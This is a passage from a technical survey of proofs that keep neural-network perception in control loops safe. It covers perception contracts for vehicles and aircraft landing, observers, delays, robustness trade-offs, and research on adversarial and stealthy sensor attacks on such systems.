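Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the system is safe in the cells with high precision, which is too strong because the proof holds only if every estimate conforms. At a precision of 90% and ten images per second, a three-second drive would have a 96% probability of including at least one non-conforming estimate, if the errors were independent. Such an estimate would not necessarily cause an accident, but the proof would no longer cover the drive. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading precision as a probability of safety, since their test images may not be distributed like those on a real road.

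In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) learn contracts for the same two vehicles as logical formulas. A decision-tree learner proposes a formula that holds for all the recorded pairs of true and estimated values. A verifier then either proves that the formula preserves the invariant or returns a counterexample for the learner's next attempt. Conformance is again unproven, because nobody has a formal description of which images belong to which true state.

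One proposal is to test conformance on vehicles with extra sensors that measure the true state. This is stricter than watching whether the car stays in its lane, because an estimate that is harmless on a dry road may still violate a contract that also covers wet roads. Mitra and colleagues point out that an ordinary vehicle cannot run this check on itself because it does not know its true state. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications*, therefore learn a contract in the other direction for a quadcopter, which gives a set that contains the true value with high probability.

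### Lyapunov perception contracts

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, replace the contract's safety requirement with a stability requirement. The engineer chooses a target set X* around the equilibrium and a function V that is larger everywhere outside X* than inside it. The contract M is correct if

∇V(x) · f(x, k(y)) ≤ −W(x)

for every state x outside X* and every estimate y in M(x), where W is positive outside X*. The left-hand side is the rate of change of V when the controller acts on y. If the network conforms, V keeps falling outside X*, and the state converges to X*.

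For the scalar loop with V = x²/2, the rate of change of V is x(x − 3x̂). For positive x, V decreases exactly when x̂ > x/3. The estimate must have the right sign and more than a third of the true size. It can be too large by any amount, since a larger estimate only pushes the state back harder, although a digital controller would overshoot. The small-gain condition limits errors in both directions, so it is stricter than necessary here. If the error never exceeds 0.1, the requirement can fail only within 0.15 of the equilibrium. The smallest possible target set is then |x| ≤ 0.15, which matches the gain of 3/2 times the error bound.

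The algorithm DaReLPC searches for a contract and for the environments in which it holds:

1. It draws random states and environments and records the network's estimates. Regression fits the centre of M(x), and quantile regression fits a radius that depends on the state, so that a chosen fraction of the estimates lies inside the ball.
2. It divides the region of interest into a fine grid. In each cell, the tool CROWN computes a guaranteed upper bound on the rate of change of V over all states in the cell and all their allowed estimates.
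3. If the bound is negative in every cell outside X*, the search ends. Otherwise, the algorithm shrinks the range of environments towards a nominal one, such as clear daylight, and fits a new contract.

The remaining environments form an operating design domain, the range of conditions in which engineers can vouch for the system. The proof also requires trajectories to stay in the region of interest. Engineers can ensure this by allowing only initial states from which V would have to increase before the state could leave the region.

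### Landing an aircraft by camera

Both papers by Li and colleagues study a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway from 2,300 metres away at 10 metres per second on a 3-degree slope. A network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's position from them.

In 2023, Li and colleagues required the aircraft to stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes. After 12 rounds of refinement, their algorithm found a set of lighting conditions for which it could prove correctness, and 92.4% of the sampled estimates conformed. All 30 simulated landings in these conditions stayed inside the boxes. One of them left the region calculated to contain every possible trajectory, which can happen because not all estimates conformed. Outside these conditions, eight of ten landings failed.

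The search also found a hazard that simple brightness limits would have missed. At nearly normal brightness, sun glare at certain angles hid the key points, although sun at the same angles helped the network in dim light.

The same method found safe fog and light levels for a drone that flies through gates, although only 72.4% of the sampled estimates conformed. All 20 simulated flights inside these limits succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside them failed.

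In 2025, Li and colleagues applied the Lyapunov version to two sets of images. The first came from the Gazebo simulator, with varying brightness and sun angle. The second came from Google Earth and showed Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying brightness and snow. For each set, the algorithm found a contract and a range of environments with an irregular, non-convex shape.

Even if every estimate conforms, the guarantee doesn't show that the aircraft reaches the target set before touchdown. V is half the squared position error plus a term for the orientation, and the target set, V ≤ 6.48, keeps the aircraft within 3.6 metres of its reference path. Outside this set, V has to fall by at least 0.001 per second. An aircraft 10 metres off its path has a V of at least 50, so at this rate it could take 12 hours to reach the target set, whereas the approach lasts less than four minutes. V may fall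 much faster in practice, but the inequality doesn't guarantee this. It does show that an aircraft already in the target set stays there. The aircraft model is also simple, with no wind and a controller that sets the speed and turning rates directly.

Sampling can only show that a large fraction of estimates conform to the contract. Li and colleagues state that their algorithm always returns a valid contract, but their definition requires every estimate to conform. Even estimating that fraction requires fresh test images, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, and the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples used for the estimate.

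Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Mitra's team has proved the safety of lane tracking and aircraft landing systems, and that Boeing planned to test the approach on an experimental aircraft. The proofs apply to the loop with the contract in place of the network.

### Proofs with a model of the image

Proving conformance requires a mathematical description of the image at each state. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses one for simple simulated scenes. The paper's networks turn an image directly into a control input, so the proof has to cover the whole path from state to input.

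One verification method splits the scene into objects and describes how each one moves in the image. In Acrobot, a pendulum with two links, the first link rotates about a fixed point and the second about the end of the first. If the first angle lies between 45 and 50 degrees and the second between 10 and 13, the tool DeepG computes two linear functions per pixel for each object, which enclose the pixel's value over that whole range. A blending step combines these into bounds for the full image, and CROWN propagates the bounds through the network. The resulting output bounds and the plant's equations give a box that contains every possible next state, and this box is the starting set for the next step.

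Most network verifiers instead let each pixel vary independently within a fixed range. This works poorly for motion. When a black link on a white background moves by one pixel, the pixels at its edge switch between black and white, and a range wide enough to include that change would allow every possible image.

Estornell and colleagues tested their method on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Acrobot, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, computing the image bounds took about 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and pole, and 26 for Acrobot. An earlier tool, NNLander-VeriF, verified a landing controller with black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. In 2022, Hsieh and colleagues called this the largest image input they knew of in such a study.

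The boxes are useful for several time steps but widen as errors accumulate, so they do not establish safety over unlimited time. The proof covers every image that the model can produce. But a real camera also records shadows, blur and dirt, which the proof does not cover unless the model includes them. Estornell and colleagues say that real-world use would need further guarantees linking simulation to reality. Other researchers train a second network to generate realistic images, but it may not generate every image that the real camera would record.

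### Sizing several networks

When different networks estimate different parts of the state, the controller may tolerate more error in one part than in another. In *Safety-Driven DNN Sizing for Vehicular CPS*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) use this difference to divide limited graphics-processor memory among three networks. The networks use LiDAR scans to estimate the width of a race track, a small car's distance from the wall, and the car's heading. The researchers ranked these quantities by how strongly errors in them affect a linearised model of the car. Width and wall distance each had a sensitivity of 5.62 and heading had 5.28, so the researchers predicted that the networks for width and wall distance should be larger.

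They tested this in simulation from 21 starting states. The table shows how far, on average, the car strayed from the path it would have followed with exact estimates.

| Width network | Wall-distance network | Heading network | Total | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 kB | 192 kB | 24 kB | 408 kB | 0.052 |
| 24 kB | 192 kB | 192 kB | 408 kB | 0.069 |
| 192 kB | 24 kB | 192 kB | 408 kB | 0.074 |
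| 192 kB | 24 kB | 24 kB | 240 kB | 0.063 |
| 66 kB | 24 kB | 24 kB | 114 kB | 0.053 |
| 24 kB | 66 kB | 24 kB | 114 kB | 0.092 |
| 24 kB | 24 kB | 66 kB | 114 kB | 0.149 |

The best division of 114 kB among the three networks performs almost as well as the best division of 408 kB, and better than the other two divisions of 408 kB. Larger networks do not always help, since enlarging the width network from 66 to 192 kB while keeping the other two networks at 24 kB each increased the deviation.

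The results do not clearly confirm the sensitivity ranking, because the sensitivities differ by only 6%. A simpler explanation for the results is that the smallest version of the width network is very inaccurate. Increasing its size from 24 to 66 kB cuts its mean squared error from 0.81 to 0.23, while the heading network improves only from 0.093 to 0.076. The ranking method also assumes that an error has no effect at equilibrium. In the scalar loop, an error has the same effect at every state, but the method would give that error a sensitivity of zero.

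An engineer who wants a proof can use the loop's actual tolerance instead. The car with p″ = −p − 2p′ stays in its lane if its position error E₁ and velocity error E₂ satisfy E₁ + 2E₂ ≤ 1. The engineer can then pick the smallest pair of networks whose known worst-case error bounds satisfy this inequality. Lowering the velocity error by 0.1 metres per second helps satisfy it as much as lowering the position error by 0.2 metres. Zhu and colleagues report only mean squared errors, which are not enough for this calculation.

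## Partial, delayed and filtered estimates

A single camera image does not show a car's sideways velocity, and subtracting successive positions gives a poor estimate of it. With position errors of up to 0.1 metres and ten images a second, the result may be off by 2 metres per second. An observer does better because it also uses the equations of motion. It simulates the car with the same inputs the real car receives, and corrects the simulated state whenever the simulated position differs from the network's estimate.

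### Velocity from a position estimate

Let the car's position p obey p″ = u, and let the network return y = p + n, where the error n is at most 0.1 metres in size. The observer computes a position p̂ and a velocity v̂ from

dp̂/dt = v̂ + 2λ(y − p̂)
dv̂/dt = u + λ²(y − p̂).

These correction terms place both of the observer's poles at −λ, so with a perfect network its errors decay roughly like exp(−λt). Subtracting the car's own equations cancels u, so the errors do not depend on how the car drives. Once the initial error has died out, the velocity error is

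λ² ∫₀^∞ (1 − λs)·exp(−λs)·n(t − s) ds.

The integral of λ²·|1 − λs|·exp(−λs) is 2λ/e, or about 0.74λ. The velocity error is therefore at most 0.15 metres per second for λ = 2 and 0.74 for λ = 10.

A constant error n causes no velocity error. The worst case is an error that stays at −0.1 metres for a long time and then jumps to +0.1, which the observer registers as motion. A network whose estimates jump between nearly identical measurements, as GeoTransformer's did, is therefore especially harmful to velocity estimates. The observer's position error can reach 0.127 metres whatever the value of λ, slightly more than the network's own error.

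### Why a cascade of ISS systems is ISS

The network's error now reaches the controller through the observer. Suppose the observer is ISS with gain γ₂ from the network's error n to the estimation error e, and the controller is ISS with gain γ₁ from e to the state. Liberzon points out that these two properties make the whole loop ISS with respect to n. The proof has three steps, with N as the largest size of n:

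1. The observer's inequality bounds e at all times, and the controller's inequality then bounds the state.
2. An ISS inequality can start at any time, so start the controller's at time t/2. By then the observer's initial error has had time to fade. Between t/2 and t, the size of e is at most β₂(|e(0)|, t/2) + γ₂(N).
3. The effect of the state at t/2 fades during the second half of the interval. As t grows, every term that depends on the initial values vanishes, and the lasting deviation is at most γ₁(γ₂(N)).

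The domain in which the network's bound holds must leave room for the transient, when e can be much larger than γ₂(N).

For the car, the feedback u = −p̂ − 2v̂ gives the loop p″ = −p − 2p′, whose lasting deviation is at most the position error plus twice the velocity error. The table compares this cascade bound with the exact worst case, found by solving the car and observer equations together.

| λ | Time for an initial velocity error to shrink by 90% | Largest velocity error | Largest error in commanded acceleration | Cascade bound on deviation | Exact largest deviation |
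|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 s | 0.15 m/s | 0.40 m/s² | 0.42 m | 0.16 m |
| 5 | 0.78 s | 0.37 m/s | 0.84 m/s² | 0.86 m | 0.15 m |
| 10 | 0.39 s | 0.74 m/s | 1.57 m/s² | 1.60 m | 0.14 m |

A faster observer corrects a wrong initial velocity sooner but magnifies the network's errors. With λ = 10, the cascade bound no longer guarantees that the car stays within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. The exact deviation is much smaller and falls slightly, because the car's inertia smooths out brief velocity errors. The drawback in this loop is a rougher control input. If the actuators saturate or the plant is nonlinear, the exact calculation no longer applies, and the cascade bound may be the only one available.

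*Determination of Bandwidth of Q-filter in Disturbance Observers* (Kim and Shim, 2025) describes a similar trade-off for observers that estimate an unknown disturbance. Without measurement noise, a faster filter brings the loop closer to its intended behaviour, but with noise, a filter that is too fast can make the loop's behaviour worse. *Hybrid multi-observer for improving estimation performance* (2023) combines several observers to ease the trade-off, while keeping the estimation error input-to-state stable (ISS) with respect to disturbances and noise.

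### Nonlinear observers

Like a stable linear loop, a linear observer whose error decays without noise is automatically ISS with respect to measurement errors. For nonlinear plants, Liberzon knew in 2008 of only a narrow class with a suitable observer,

dx/dt = Ax + g(u, y), with y = Cx,

where g has a finite Lipschitz constant. The nonlinear term depends only on the input and on quantities that the sensor measures. The observer can therefore evaluate g at the measurement, and a measurement error n changes the result by at most a constant times |n|. The rest of the error equation is linear.

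Shim and Liberzon (2016), in *Nonlinear Observers Robust to Measurement Disturbances in an ISS Sense*, weakened the requirement. Their property, quasi-disturbance-to-error stability, requires an ISS bound on the observer's error only as long as the plant's state and input remain bounded, and the gain may depend on those bounds.

Suppose the sensor measures p, and an unmeasured quantity z obeys dz/dt = −z + p². An observer that simulates this equation with the measurement p + n has an error that obeys

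de/dt = −e + 2pn + n².

If n never exceeds 0.1, the lasting error is at most 0.21 when |p| stays below 1, and 2.01 when |p| stays below 10. No single gain works for all p, so the observer is not ISS, but it has the weaker property. That property is enough if the machine provably stays in a known region. A first-exit argument can prove this if the controller tolerates the resulting error.

Shim and Liberzon give Lyapunov conditions for checking the property and show that some well-known observers have it while others do not. They cover observers that estimate the whole state and reduced-order observers, which estimate only the part the sensor does not measure. *Quasi-ISS reduced-order observers and quantized output feedback* gives a design for the reduced-order case.

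The cascade proof also assumes that the observer's error does not grow with the plant's state. If it does, the state and the error can amplify each other. Liberzon, following a suggestion by Murat Arcak, allows this dependence if the two gains satisfy a small-gain condition.

### Images that arrive rarely or late

Between images, an observer has only its simulation, and on an unstable plant the simulation drifts away from the truth. *Discrete Nonlinear Observers for Inertial Navigation* bounds the error in this case. Let a be the fastest rate at which errors grow in the simulation, Δ the time between measurements, and k the fraction of the simulation's error that remains after a correction. Without other disturbances, the bound R on the estimation error changes at each measurement to

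R_new = k·exp(aΔ)·R_old + (1 − k)·N.

For the plant dx/dt = x + u, a is 1. With N = 0.1, k = 0.5 and an image every 0.1 time units, the bound settles at 0.11 just after each correction. With one image per time unit, the drift multiplies the error by 2.7 between images, so the bound grows without limit for the same k. To prevent this, k must be below 0.37, which gives the images more weight. *Robust nonlinear observer design based on impulsive dissipativity* (2020) derives a minimum and a maximum time between measurements for a class of nonlinear observers that correct their estimates in jumps.

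With delay, the network's estimate may accurately describe the state when the image was taken but be out of date when the controller uses it. With u = −3x̂, the same plant becomes unstable if the estimate is more than about 0.435 time units old, even if the network is perfect. A simple proof treats the state's change during the delay d as an estimation error. The state's rate of change is at most four times its largest recent magnitude, so the error is at most 4d times that magnitude. With the loop's gain of 3/2, the small-gain condition guarantees stability for d below 1/6.

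An observer can compensate for a longer delay by estimating the state at the moment the image was taken, then simulating the plant forward to the present with the stored inputs. For this plant, the prediction multiplies the estimation error by exp(d), so the gain from the network's error to the state rises from 1.5 to 1.7 for d = 0.1 and to 4.1 for d = 1. The method needs accurate timestamps, which Ingenuity lost on its sixth flight. A timestamp error of 0.1 seconds adds half a metre to the position error of a machine moving at 5 metres per second.

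### Seeking the cheapest equilibrium

Cothren and colleagues avoid these difficulties by keeping the network out of the fast, stabilising part of the loop. Their 2022 controller slowly steers an already stable plant towards the equilibrium that minimises an overall objective function. The plant's equilibrium must be the sum of one part that depends on the input and another that depends on the disturbance, so that the controller can compute how its input shifts the equilibrium without knowing the disturbance. The objective must also be smooth and strongly convex, so that it has a single minimum.

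The network's error causes an error in the controller's cost gradient. The theorem allows a gradient error of up to γ‖z‖ + δ, where z is the distance from the optimum and γ and δ are constants. The γ‖z‖ term slows convergence, and the proof requires γ to stay below a limit. The δ term causes a lasting deviation.

In one simulation, a wheeled robot had to reach a target, and a network located the robot in blurry aerial images of 64 by 64 pixels. The training set had 122,880 images, covering every pixel position in 30 orientations. The robot settled near the target rather than exactly on it, partly because the network could only choose among pixel positions. However, the images affected only the reference point that the robot drove towards. In the equations, the onboard controller that steers the robot to this point uses the robot's true position and heading. The simulation therefore does not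 test whether the robot would remain stable if the onboard controller used the network's estimates.

In another simulation, the controller adjusted restrictions on social contact during an epidemic, balancing a desired level of infections against a desired level of restrictions. The network estimated the infected share of the population from four artificial signals, and the lasting error was about 0.01. With exact information, the controller converged to the optimum.

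Cothren and colleagues also train a network to learn an unknown cost from samples. The controller then estimates the cost's slope by evaluating the network at two points a distance 2ε apart. If the learned cost is off by at most 0.01, the slope may be off by up to 0.1 for ε = 0.1 and up to 1 for ε = 0.01. A larger ε reduces this error but adds another when the cost is not quadratic, because the slope is estimated over a wider interval.

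The first controller assumes a continuous stream of estimates. Cothren, Bianchin and colleagues (2022), in *Perception-Based Sampled-Data Optimization of Dynamical Systems*, update the input only when an image arrives and hold it constant until the next one. The loop is locally ISS with respect to the network's error, the speed of the disturbance and the movement of the optimum between updates. Surprisingly, the theorem sets a minimum time τ between images instead of a maximum:

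τ > (1/d₃)·log(d₂/d₁).

Here d₃ is the rate at which a Lyapunov function of the plant decays, and d₁ and d₂ are that function's lower and upper bounds relative to the squared distance from equilibrium. The plant needs this time to settle because the controller treats the current state as the equilibrium for the current input.

The condition is not sufficient on its own. The proof also needs the powers of a 2 × 2 matrix to shrink to zero, which may not happen when τ is near the minimum. For example, when d₁ = d₃ = 1, d₂ = 4, the equilibrium equals the input, the cost is x²/2 and the step size is 0.1, the printed condition requires τ above 1.39, but the matrix's powers shrink to zero only for τ above 2.77.

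In a simulated roundabout, this controller steered a vehicle past five checkpoints and avoided the obstacles. The network had trained on 94,500 aerial images, all showing the vehicle on the road, so the test does not measure how accurate its estimates would be if the vehicle left the road.

### Planning inside a tube

In *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022) put the network's estimates inside the stabilising loop. Their network estimates only what an image shows, such as a car's position and heading, and an observer estimates its velocity. Before the machine moves, a planner surrounds each candidate path with a tube that should contain the true state throughout the run.

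The tubes come from contraction theory, which studies how the distance between two trajectories shrinks over time. The distances use a metric that the designer chooses to make them shrink steadily, so they are not ordinary distances in metres. Let d_c be the distance from the planned to the true state, and d_e the distance from the true to the estimated state. They satisfy

dd_c/dt ≤ −λ_c·d_c + L·d_e + a
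dd_e/dt ≤ −λ_e·d_e + b,

where λ_c and λ_e are the contraction rates of the controller and the observer, L measures how strongly a wrong estimate disturbs the controller, a bounds the effect of disturbances on the plant, and b adds the network's error and sensor noise. This is the cascade argument with explicit numbers. For the simulated car, λ_c is 2.5 and L is 3.28, so each unit of lasting estimation distance adds 1.3 units to the tracking distance.

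Many inputs would bring the machine closer to its path at the required rate, and an error in the estimate does no harm if the controller still chooses one of them. Chou and colleagues therefore reduce L by measuring the distance from the chosen input to the nearest of these inputs, instead of to the input the controller would choose with the true state.

They also offer three bounds on the network's error. One is a single number for the whole training domain, which is simple but too large if the error has a few spikes. Another starts from the errors at nearby training points and grows with the width of the tube. This makes b depend on d_c, so a wider tube permits a larger error, which widens the tube further. The third avoids this growth by taking the largest training error in the tube and adding a fixed margin for the gaps between samples.

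The planner grows a tree of possible motions and rejects any whose tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted domain, the region where the network's error bound, the controller and the observer are all valid. Chou and colleagues compared it with two simpler planners, one that ignored the limits of the trusted domain and one that assumed perfect state estimates when computing its tubes. The table shows how many simulated runs left the tracking tube.

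| Machine | Runs | Full method | Ignoring the trusted domain | Assuming perfect estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with colour and depth camera | 150 | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| Planar quadrotor with colour camera | 150 | 0 | 61 | 142 |

A car can leave the tube without crashing, but some runs with each of the two simpler planners did crash. In one of these runs, the plan took the car outside the region covered by the training data. The network's error grew, the observer's estimate became inaccurate, and the controller then drove the car off its path.

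A robot arm holding a rubber duck had to determine the duck's orientation to within 0.1 radians in each of three angles. With the full method, the arm moved to positions where the network was more accurate and succeeded in all 100 runs, compared with 79 for the planner that ignored the trusted domain and 7 for an arm that stayed still. In one of that planner's failures, the duck left the camera's view.

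The guarantee is only probabilistic, because Chou and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constants and error bounds from samples. Their statistical method reaches the chosen confidence only in the limit of infinitely many samples. They also assume that the robot knows the layout of the obstacles, and they tested only in simulation. Planning took an average of 2.5 minutes for the car and 6 minutes for the quadrotor, so in this form the method suits routes that the engineer can plan in advance.

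### Networks with memory

An engineer can also train a network to act as the observer. Kaur, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Jordan Recurrent Neural Network Estimator*, use a network that receives its previous estimate along with the new measurement:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = W₃·σ(W₁yₜ₊₁ + W₂x̂ₜ).

The estimator's only memory is x̂ₜ, so without noise, the next estimation error depends only on the current error and state. Most recurrent networks also have hidden variables, which make the error harder to analyze.

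Kaur and colleagues prove that if the estimation error is ISS with the plant's state as the input, and the plant is asymptotically stable, then the state and the error both converge to zero. This ISS property is weaker than ISS with respect to measurement errors, because it allows the network to keep making errors with perfect measurements as long as the plant keeps moving. The proof assumes that the plant is already stable, so it does not apply directly if the plant needs feedback from this same network to be stable.

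The linear case shows where the dependence on the state comes from. With a linear activation, the error follows

eₜ₊₁ = W₃W₂eₜ + Bxₜ.

If the weights exactly reproduce a classical linear observer, the matrix B is zero and the error does not depend on the state. Training on noisy data does not enforce this.

The table compares the network's mean squared errors with those of a Kalman filter on the linear plant and an extended Kalman filter on the other two plants. The extended Kalman filter linearises the plant at each step.

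| Plant | Recurrent network | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring with damping | 0.0631 | 0.0653 |
| Hanging pendulum | 0.0627 | 0.0647 |
| Reversed Van der Pol oscillator | 0.0484 | 0.1025 |

For a linear plant with Gaussian noise, no estimator is more accurate on average than a correctly initialised Kalman filter. The network's small advantage on this plant probably comes from the filter's larger error at the start of each run, when neither estimator was given the initial state.

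Kaur and colleagues also trained a second network as an ISS-Lyapunov function for the pendulum's estimation error, and verified it with the solver dReal. The certificate is very loose, because the function is guaranteed to fall only when the error is more than 10,000 times as large as the state. It therefore supports convergence when the pendulum comes to rest, but gives no useful bound on the error while the pendulum swings.

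### Verifying the controller and observer together

The car's table showed how much weaker a proof's guarantee can be when it treats the observer and the controller separately. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) instead train a neural controller, a neural observer and a Lyapunov function together. The Lyapunov function depends on the plant's state and the estimation error, so it can account for errors that the plant smooths out.

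During training, a fast search looks for states where the Lyapunov function fails to decrease, and the networks train on these counterexamples. Afterwards, a verifier divides the region into small cells and computes guaranteed bounds on the networks' outputs in each. If the function decreases everywhere in the region except at the equilibrium, and no trajectory can leave the region, then every trajectory that starts in the region converges to the equilibrium. The region is defined over both the state and the estimation error, so the observer's initial estimate must also be close enough to the true state.

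The verifier needs a formula for the measurement as well as for the plant. An engineer can write one for a pendulum's angle or for a LiDAR in a simple geometric scene, but not for a camera on a real road. Instead, the engineer can model the output of the camera's perception network as the true position plus a bounded error, and verify the loop for every such error. The proof again depends on a worst-case bound on the network's error.

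## Attacks, unseen conditions and probabilistic bounds

Engineers establish a network's error bound before deployment, but the bound can fail in operation. The machine may encounter fog, glare or a moved landmark that was absent from the data used to derive it. An attacker may change the sensor input slightly so that the network misreads an image it would otherwise have read accurately. An attacker may also replace the measurements with false ones that look normal. The network then reads them correctly, but they describe a state that the machine is not in.

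### Conditions absent from the data

Suppose the corridor drone works out its offset from the midline using a stripe painted 0.3 metres right of the midline, and someone repaints the stripe 0.3 metres left of the midline. The network still locates the stripe to the centimetre, but the drone now steers towards a point 0.6 metres left of the midline and hits the wall, which is 0.5 metres from the midline. More samples of the old corridor would not have helped, because repainting the stripe changed h, the map from states to measurements.

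If engineers can list the conditions in advance, they can sample those too, but the number of samples rises quickly. A grid with a spacing bound of 0.01 takes 125,000 samples for a ground robot's position and heading. Adding brightness and fog density, with 50 values each, raises this to 312.5 million, or about a year of recording at ten samples per second. A perception contract can instead cover only some environments, as in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), but then someone has to keep the machine within them.

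A designer can foresee rain but may still leave it out of the training data. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) used the CARLA simulator to compute the errors of a learned camera-based position estimate in clear weather and in rain. The two error distributions differed, and a filter designed for the clear-weather errors performed poorly in rain.

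### Accuracy against robustness

The theorem in that paper concerns the filter that processes the network's output. It treats the network as a linear sensor with Gaussian noise:

x⁺ = Ax + w, y = Cx + v,

where w is a random disturbance and v is the network's error, with covariance R. The filter corrects its prediction with a constant gain K:

x̂⁺ = Ax̂ + K(y⁺ − CAx̂).

Let P(K) be the filter's long-run mean squared error and S(K) the rate at which P(K) rises as the noise variances rise. Al Makdah and colleagues prove a strict trade-off between error and sensitivity: among filters with P(K) at most δ, the smallest achievable S(K) falls as δ rises. The Kalman filter has the smallest error, so it is the most sensitive filter on this curve. For a stable plant, the other end of the curve is a filter that ignores the measurements.

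In this example, the plant is x⁺ = 0.9x + w, where w has variance 1, and the network's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in clear weather and 1.5 in rain. The table compares the Kalman filter designed for clear weather with one that gives the measurements less weight.

| Gain K | Root-mean-square error, clear | Root-mean-square error, rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 (Kalman) | 0.45 | 1.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.01 |

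The cautious filter is more accurate once the standard deviation of the network's error exceeds about 0.86.

Al Makdah and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated path-following vehicle. The Kalman filter tracked better at the noise variance it was designed for, 0.1, and the robust filter tracked better at 2.5. They also tested six filters on the non-Gaussian error distributions from CARLA. The most accurate filter in clear weather again lost the largest share of its performance in rain.

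The theorem proves less about deep networks than the paper's title suggests. The proof represents the network only by the covariance of its errors, so it does not show that an accurate network must be fragile. Training on rainy images could reduce the errors in rain without changing the filter. The trade-off also does not apply to a filter that recognises rain and changes its gain, because the theorem assumes one gain for all conditions.

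As Al Makdah and colleagues point out, the sensitivity S(K) also measures average performance, not the damage from a single worst-case change. In the example, a constant measurement error of 1 shifts the Kalman filter's estimate by 0.98 and the cautious filter's by 0.91. The cautious filter therefore helps against noise that averages out, but very little against a constant error such as one caused by a moved landmark.

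Some evidence suggests that limits from linear theory reappear with learned perception. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) describes tests in which controllers used images to balance a pole on a cart. The largest angle from which the controller could recover shrank as the camera observed a lower point on the pole and the measurements became noisier. With only a few hundred data points, one method reached the best performance its type of model allowed, so more data would not have removed the limit.

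### Small changes to the sensor input

If an attacker can change each pixel only slightly, a verifier can compute how far the network's output could move. Wang and colleagues first compute a rough range for every neuron, then tighten the ranges layer by layer with linear and integer programs. To save time, they include only a few preceding layers in each program.

They tested this on a small network that decides whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, giving an output near 0 or near 1. Each pixel of the 28-by-28 image could change by up to 0.01. The table gives results for 100 images and three versions of the network, using the output before the final activation.

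| Final activation | Range of outputs | Average bounds on the change | Widest bounds on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 to 1.19 | −0.10 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.29 |
| ReLU | −2.12 to 1.23 | −0.19 to 0.19 | −0.47 to 0.51 |
| Sigmoid | −15.9 to 14.7 | −2.23 to 1.80 | −4.88 to 2.90 |

The widest bounds are large for such small changes, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the calculation overestimates the real effect. The bounds also apply only near the 100 images. Computing the tightest such bound for all images is NP-hard, and the methods Wang and colleagues cite work only for small, simple networks. A Lipschitz constant covers all images but usually gives a looser bound.

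A separate study in the paper took an error bound as given and checked whether an electric motor's speed and current would stay between −0.5 and 0.5 for the next 15 control steps, or 0.3 seconds. It verified three of four controllers for errors of up to 0.05, although all four were asymptotically stable. One of the three failed from 0.1. That failure is weak evidence against the controller, because both estimates started at 0.45, so an error of 0.1 could already put the true values at 0.55, outside the limits. The paper does not verify a complete loop, because the digit network is unrelated to the motor.

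GUARDIAN, the safety filter by Rober and colleagues, connects the two steps while the machine runs. It starts from a bound b on the network's error for unaltered measurements and a limit ε on the attacker's change to each input value. At every step, it does the following:

1. The verifier CROWN computes the range of estimates that the network could return for any measurement within ε of the received one.
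2. The filter widens this range by b on every side. The result is a set that contains the true state.
3. If the ordinary controller's input keeps every state in the set safe under the worst disturbance, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, it applies the input with the best worst case.

A state counts as safe here if some sequence of inputs starting from that state can still prevent a violation. A computer determines in advance which states on a grid are safe.

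The safety theorem makes two assumptions. In each region near the boundary of the safe set, one direction of control must help at every state. The set of possible states must also be small enough that it never includes states that need opposite inputs. For example, when an aircraft is near the left edge of a runway, turning right helps at every position in the set of possible positions. Engineers can check the first assumption in advance, but the machine has to check the second at every step.

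Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second on a 20-metre-wide runway. The network used images of only 8 by 16 pixels. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.021, the unprotected aircraft left the runway, while the aircraft with GUARDIAN stayed on it. For about 3 metres of the protected run, the set of possible positions extended past the runway's edge, and the filter commanded a full right turn. GUARDIAN's calculation took 0.032 seconds of each 0.1-second step.

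In a sample of 100,000 paths that the aircraft could have taken given the same images, every path stayed on the runway. These paths are alternative versions of one attacked run, so they check the theorem but do not measure how well the filter performs under different attacks.

In another test, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. The vehicle was more vulnerable when the landmarks formed a rough triangle than when they formed a square. GUARDIAN kept the vehicle farther from the boundary where its estimates were most vulnerable.

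GUARDIAN's proof covers one control input at a time, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The proof also depends on b, which Rober and colleagues assume engineers can determine and verify by calibration after training. That calibration again requires bounding a maximum from samples.

### False measurements that look normal

An attacker who controls the sensor does not have to keep the changes to its data small. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, 2022) studied when such an attacker could force a machine into an unsafe region without being detected. They call an attack stealthy if no detector can reliably distinguish the false data from normal operation.

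If an attacker knows the plant's equations and has an almost exact estimate of its current state, the probability of staying undetected can be arbitrarily close to one. Without that estimate, the attacker's chances depend on how well the loop performs in normal operation and how far the attacker wants to push the plant. For linear plants, the attacker does not need the accurate estimate.

Plants that diverge quickly without control are the most vulnerable. A controller corrects only the deviations that appear in its measurements, so an unstable plant drifts away by itself if its deviation is hidden from them. In the plant dx/dt = x + u, a hidden deviation of 0.01 grows to 1 in 4.6 time units.

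An attacker has stronger guarantees of staying hidden when a nonlinear loop converges faster. This is surprising because control engineers usually want fast convergence, which makes the loop recover sooner from ordinary errors.

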